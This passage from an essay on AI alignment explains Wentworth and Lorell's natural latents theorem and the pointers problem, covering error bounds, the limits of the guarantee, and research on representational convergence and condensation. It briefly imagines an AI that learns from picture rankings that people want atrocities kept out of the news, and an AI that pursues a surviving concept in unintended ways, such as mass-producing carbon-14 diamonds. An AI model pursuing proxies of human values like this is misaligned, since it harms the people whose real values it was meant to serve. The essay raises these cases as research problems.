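These redefinition tests measure whether a model uses a word as instructed, not whether its moral judgements change as a result. A model told that "person" now includes chimpanzees might answer every question about the word correctly and still give chimpanzees no more weight in its decisions. That could be reasonable if only the usage of the word had changed. To find out what the model values, researchers could use the test suggested for species counts. They would change only the definition, then only the facts about chimpanzees, and see which change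 altered the model's choices.

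## When a concept is guaranteed to survive a new theory

Tests like these show designers what has already happened to a concept. Designers would benefit more from knowing which concepts will still make sense in a theory nobody has thought of yet. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and David Lorell published a theorem in 2025 that answers this question for some concepts.

### The pointers problem

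People mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly. Light reaches their eyes, and from it they infer the trees, cars and other people around them. Statisticians call such things latent variables, meaning unobserved quantities in a model that explain patterns in the observed data. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that human values are hard for an AI to learn because they depend on latent variables.

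Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which world is best. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. The person will rank that world low only if a picture shows evidence of the genocide, so the AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would not solve the problem. They can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit their model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern thinker's. People's behavior also doesn't reveal everything they value, because they care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

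The AI therefore has to care about the actual state of whatever the person has in mind. But the person might care about the happiness of ghosts. The AI would then predict badly if it adopted the person's world-model, and its own model might contain nothing for the person's values to refer to. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model. An agent faces the same problem in an ontological crisis, where the other model is its own later one.

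Wentworth thinks some variables do have counterparts. Anyone who examines one tree, whether a person or an alien, learns something about other trees.

### Temperature as a shared variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make this idea precise with two conditions. A tank of gas that has settled to an even temperature meets both, at least approximately. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the tank.

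The first condition is mediation. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one region by observing their motion in the other. The second is redundancy, which means that someone can work out the temperature from either region alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. A complete description of every molecule in the tank mediates between the regions, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from one region. A variable that records only whether the gas is above 20°C is redundant (unless the temperature is very close to 20°C), but it doesn't mediate, because the regions also share an exact temperature.

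The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose M mediates between the two regions, so that for someone who knows M, examining the first region gives no further information about the second. Suppose also that either region alone reveals R. If someone who knew M were still unsure about R, examining the first region would settle R and therefore give them new information about the second, which has to agree about R. This contradicts M being a mediator, so anyone who knows M must also know R.

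Wentworth and Lorell apply this to two world-models by imagining two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. A natural latent gives her that guarantee, because her variable is then redundant and his mediates. No weaker condition is enough, because Bob could use the entire state of the first region as his variable, which trivially mediates. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of the first region alone. Bob could also use the second region, so hers must be a function of that alone too.

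Suppose Alice is a scientist today and Bob is a scientist with a future theory. If Alice's concept is a natural latent and the theorem's assumptions hold, there is a map from the states of Bob's theory to the states of hers, as in de Blanc's method. The theorem shows that the map exists but not how to find it.

### Frogs from the same pond

Real concepts meet the two conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. If ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M is at most

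H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority result is nearly redundant, because the batches usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. The redundancy error is 0.058 bits, so by the theorem the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose.

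The same formula applies to classification. Suppose two kinds of frog are equally common and each pond has only one kind. Two biologists each examine one frog from the same pond. Later, a new theory describes ponds in other terms, and its variable fully explains why frogs from the same pond resemble each other, so ε_med is zero. The table shows how much of the old distinction is certain to survive.

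| Accuracy of identifying the kind from one frog | Redundancy error (bits) | Bound (bits) | Old kind recoverable from the new theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.16 | at least 92% of the time |
| 95% | 0.286 | 0.57 | at least 71% of the time |
| 89% | 0.500 | 1.00 | no better than guessing |
| 60% | 0.971 | 1.94 | no better than guessing |

The distinction between two equally common kinds carries only one bit of information, so an upper bound of 1.94 bits on the loss guarantees nothing. The new theory might preserve the old distinction or lose almost all of it.

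Biologists can make up for weak evidence by combining it. If each biologist took about 130 measurements that were 60% accurate, and the measurements were independent once the kind was known, the majority of a biologist's measurements would indicate the right kind about 99% of the time. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about dice, where treating 1,000 rolls as two groups of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observations.

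This gives a reason to expect the concept of a group to survive in some form if many genes distinguish the group. For example, geneticists can still pick out the snail darter, even if it is only a population of the stargazing darter. The concepts of the three Colorado chub would be much less likely to survive if they relied on sight alone, since observers often confused the fish.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents* suggests using the theorem to supervise an AI. If people and the AI make the same predictions about some future observations, people could send the AI to make those observations. They could then work out the variable they care about from the AI's variable, without seeing what the AI observed. The commenter adds that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. For example, a camera may record a smile without revealing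 whether the person is happy.

### Noise that never quite goes away

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes two observers who receive copies of the same random bit, except that 1% of the time a fresh random bit replaces one of the copies. On average the copies still share 0.955 bits of information. But if each observer computes something informative from their own copy, the two results are no longer certain to match.

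A follow-up, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how small the two errors can be together when two noisy measurements follow a bell curve. If the shared variable must fully explain their connection, the redundancy error approaches half a bit as the measurements become more alike, and falls to zero only if they are identical. (The post defines this error slightly differently, as what the second measurement adds for someone who has the first.) Leaving some of the connection unexplained helps, but for nearly identical measurements the best compromise still has errors of about a fifth of a bit.

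This matters less than it might seem, because the missing half-bit concerns only the precision of an estimate. If Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which adds half a bit of precision however many rolls she began with. An agent that valued warmth would have little reason to worry if a new theory left it unsure about the last decimal place of a temperature.

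### Revisions that break the guarantee

The old and new theories have to give the same probabilities for the two sets of observations, although they can disagree about everything else. Temperature probably met this condition when physicists gave up the caloric theory, since both theories predicted that thermometers at opposite ends of a settled tank would agree. A revision breaks the condition if it corrects those predictions. If biologists found that frogs from the same pond were no more alike than other frogs, the old kinds would have no resemblance to explain. Something similar happened with the listed kangaroo rat subspecies that turned out to have no distinguishing features.

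Near agreement between two theories does not guarantee that a concept in one will survive in the other. In an example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a channel receives a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so about 50 bits of evidence would convert either of them, which is very few compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits of information about the channel, and Bob's contains none.

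One commenter doubts that this is a flaw, because a single clever experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and researchers who read about it should change their concepts a great deal. That is a fair point about learning, but it means the guarantee can fail in a scientific revolution, when an AI would need it most. The post describes a way to construct latents that limits this problem, although its bound weakens as the number of observations grows.

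The new theory must also explain the whole connection between the observations. A classification by ecological niche might group frogs from many ponds because they eat the same insects, but not explain why frogs from one pond have similar DNA. Someone who knew only a frog's niche might be unable to tell which kind it belonged to under the old classification, even though nothing about the frogs had changed.

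Finally, both theories have to divide the observations in the same way. The kind of frog is what two frogs from one pond have in common. A geneticist who compares two genes within a single frog may find that they have something else in common. If minds merged, as Dai imagines, the same problem would arise for the concept of a person, because observations would no longer divide neatly by person.

### A surviving concept can still mislead

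Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the new theory contains the information needed to recover the old concept. An agent might not use that information. AIXI-atomic's model probably contains enough information to locate the diamonds in front of its webcam, but its counting rule doesn't count them.

In other cases, an agent would be wrong to transfer the value. Suppose some villagers believe that a ghost visits the attic whenever the stairs creak, and they always feel a cold draught at the same times. If either sign reliably reveals a visit, and the visit explains why the signs coincide, then the visit is a natural latent. A new theory that explains both signs by a north wind must therefore have a variable that determines when "visits" happen, and that variable is whether the wind blows from the north. "Visit" translates perfectly into the new theory, but villagers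 who wanted the ghost to be happy have no reason to want anything for the wind.

The error bounds can also hide cases that matter, because they are averages weighted by how often each case occurs. If one diamond in a million consisted of carbon-14, and the old concept left it completely open whether such stones counted, this would add only a millionth of a bit to the error. But an AI that made diamonds could produce carbon-14 ones by the ton. Its designers would still have to decide how much the AI should value those stones, even though the concept of diamond had survived almost perfectly.

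### Do values create concepts or select them?

Wentworth accepts that values affect which concepts an agent uses. An alien that observed Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he thinks the world makes a limited set of concepts available, and an agent's values only affect which of them it uses. An agent can use the concept of a tree or do without it, but no natural concept differs from it only slightly. If Wentworth is right, an AI could work out what people mean by "tree" without a detailed account of their values.

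A critic compares concepts to the palette a program chooses when reducing a picture of a dog to 100 colours. The best palette changes slightly with the dog, the camera angle and the way the program measures errors, and the critic expects concepts to vary in the same way. Wentworth replies that slight changes do no harm. Programs that sort points into clusters may disagree a little about the edges, but they will find six clusters, or three, or two, with no continuous range of options in between. This is a good answer for someone who needs to know roughly which group a word refers to, but it is less reassuring when the question is about the edge itself, such as whether a monotreme is a mammal.

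Boyd's clusters partly support Wentworth, because causal mechanisms hold them together whether or not anyone is interested in them. But those mechanisms can weaken gradually, so while two populations are separating, there may be no sharp difference between one cluster and two.

Dupré's example of cooks, who group onions by how they flavour a stew, is harder to fit into Wentworth's account. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* has a similar worry about chairs, since stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats are alike mainly in that one person can sit on them. Wentworth could reply that a mind with no interest in sitting could still discover which objects support a sitter, but it would have no reason to look. Values help to determine which observations an agent compares, and different observations can have different natural latents. Wentworth's claim is more plausible if the available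 concepts include the natural latents of every possible comparison, but that set is so large that an AI would have to know a good deal about people's interests to find the concept they meant.

The same post criticises Wentworth and Lorell for usually discussing gases, dogs and coins, and very rarely friendship or goodness. Its commenters show why moral concepts may be different. A poisoned ant trap deceives ants, but few people would call the person who set it dishonest. Soldiers who lay an ambush are deceptive too, yet it seems much worse to wave a white flag and then attack. One commenter suggests that "dishonest" partly means that the behaviour is bad. If so, two minds could agree on every prediction of people's behaviour and still disagree about who is dishonest.

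### Do neural networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think minds share many concepts in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a word might refer to. Different neural networks also seem to represent things in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives two possible reasons. Training may favour simple representations, and few representations may be good for many tasks at once.

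Research from 2026 supports a more limited kind of convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a technical challenge to the hypothesis, and concludes that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) describes a pattern in which similarity in overall geometry largely disappears, but nearest neighbours still match across networks, such as which pictures are most like a given picture of a spaniel. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that vision and language models also share large-scale relationships. This similarity generally increases as the models become more capable, although it weakens substantially under stricter measures of distance.

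*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models were most alike in how they processed their input, and less alike in how they reasoned from it. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. Because the untrained models had not learned any concepts, their score shows that high similarity is poor evidence of shared concepts. The trained models could still share some concepts despite their lower score.

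These results make it plausible that an AI and a person will agree about typical dogs and trees. They are weaker evidence of agreement about unusual cases, where exact distances matter more. Most of these networks learn from text and photographs that people produced, so their agreement may reflect a human way of dividing up the world. That agreement does not show that an AI would keep the same concepts after discovering new physics.

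### Concepts as shared notebooks

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation is also meant to explain when different minds will use the same concepts. It covers a whole system of shared variables, whereas natural latents concern one at a time. In *Condensation*, Demski explains the theory using the example of an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. The answers are in notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant label, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

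Suppose an answer about fluids and an answer about animal populations each take ten pages, and four of those pages are the same introduction to differential equations. If each answer has its own notebook, a visitor who asks both questions needs 20 pages. A single combined notebook reduces this to 16, but then a visitor with only one question also needs 16. The best arrangement is a four-page notebook on differential equations and two six-page notebooks, which requires ten pages for one question and 16 for both. Differential equations have become a separate concept because both answers use them.

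Eisenstat proved that if two people both organise the same answers almost perfectly in this sense, their systems of concepts approximately correspond. Values can clearly affect these concepts through the list of questions, since people with different interests would ask different things. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain agreement between minds without supposing that there is one correct way to represent the world. Demski points out that the mathematics does not yet reflect this aim, because under its conditions a given set of questions has a correct set of variables. The theory also does not account for how much computation is needed, and some data cannot be organised almost perfectly.

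In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat looks for versions of the theorem that would cover more realistic cases. One difficulty is that the neatest results only hold for concepts of clearly different sizes. If a tree is much larger than any of its branches, someone can work out the tree's overall shape without seeing a particular branch, and "tree" and "branch" remain separate variables. If the sizes are closer, information about the two is harder to separate.

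Another of Eisenstat's examples is a point that moves one step up or down at random. Two people might summarise its path by recording its position at different times. Their variables don't match one to one, but a few of one person's variables nearly determine each of the other's. Biological classifications can be related in a similar way. To recover Groves's 1993 genus *Microcebus*, for instance, an AI would have to combine members of two genera from the 2005 list.
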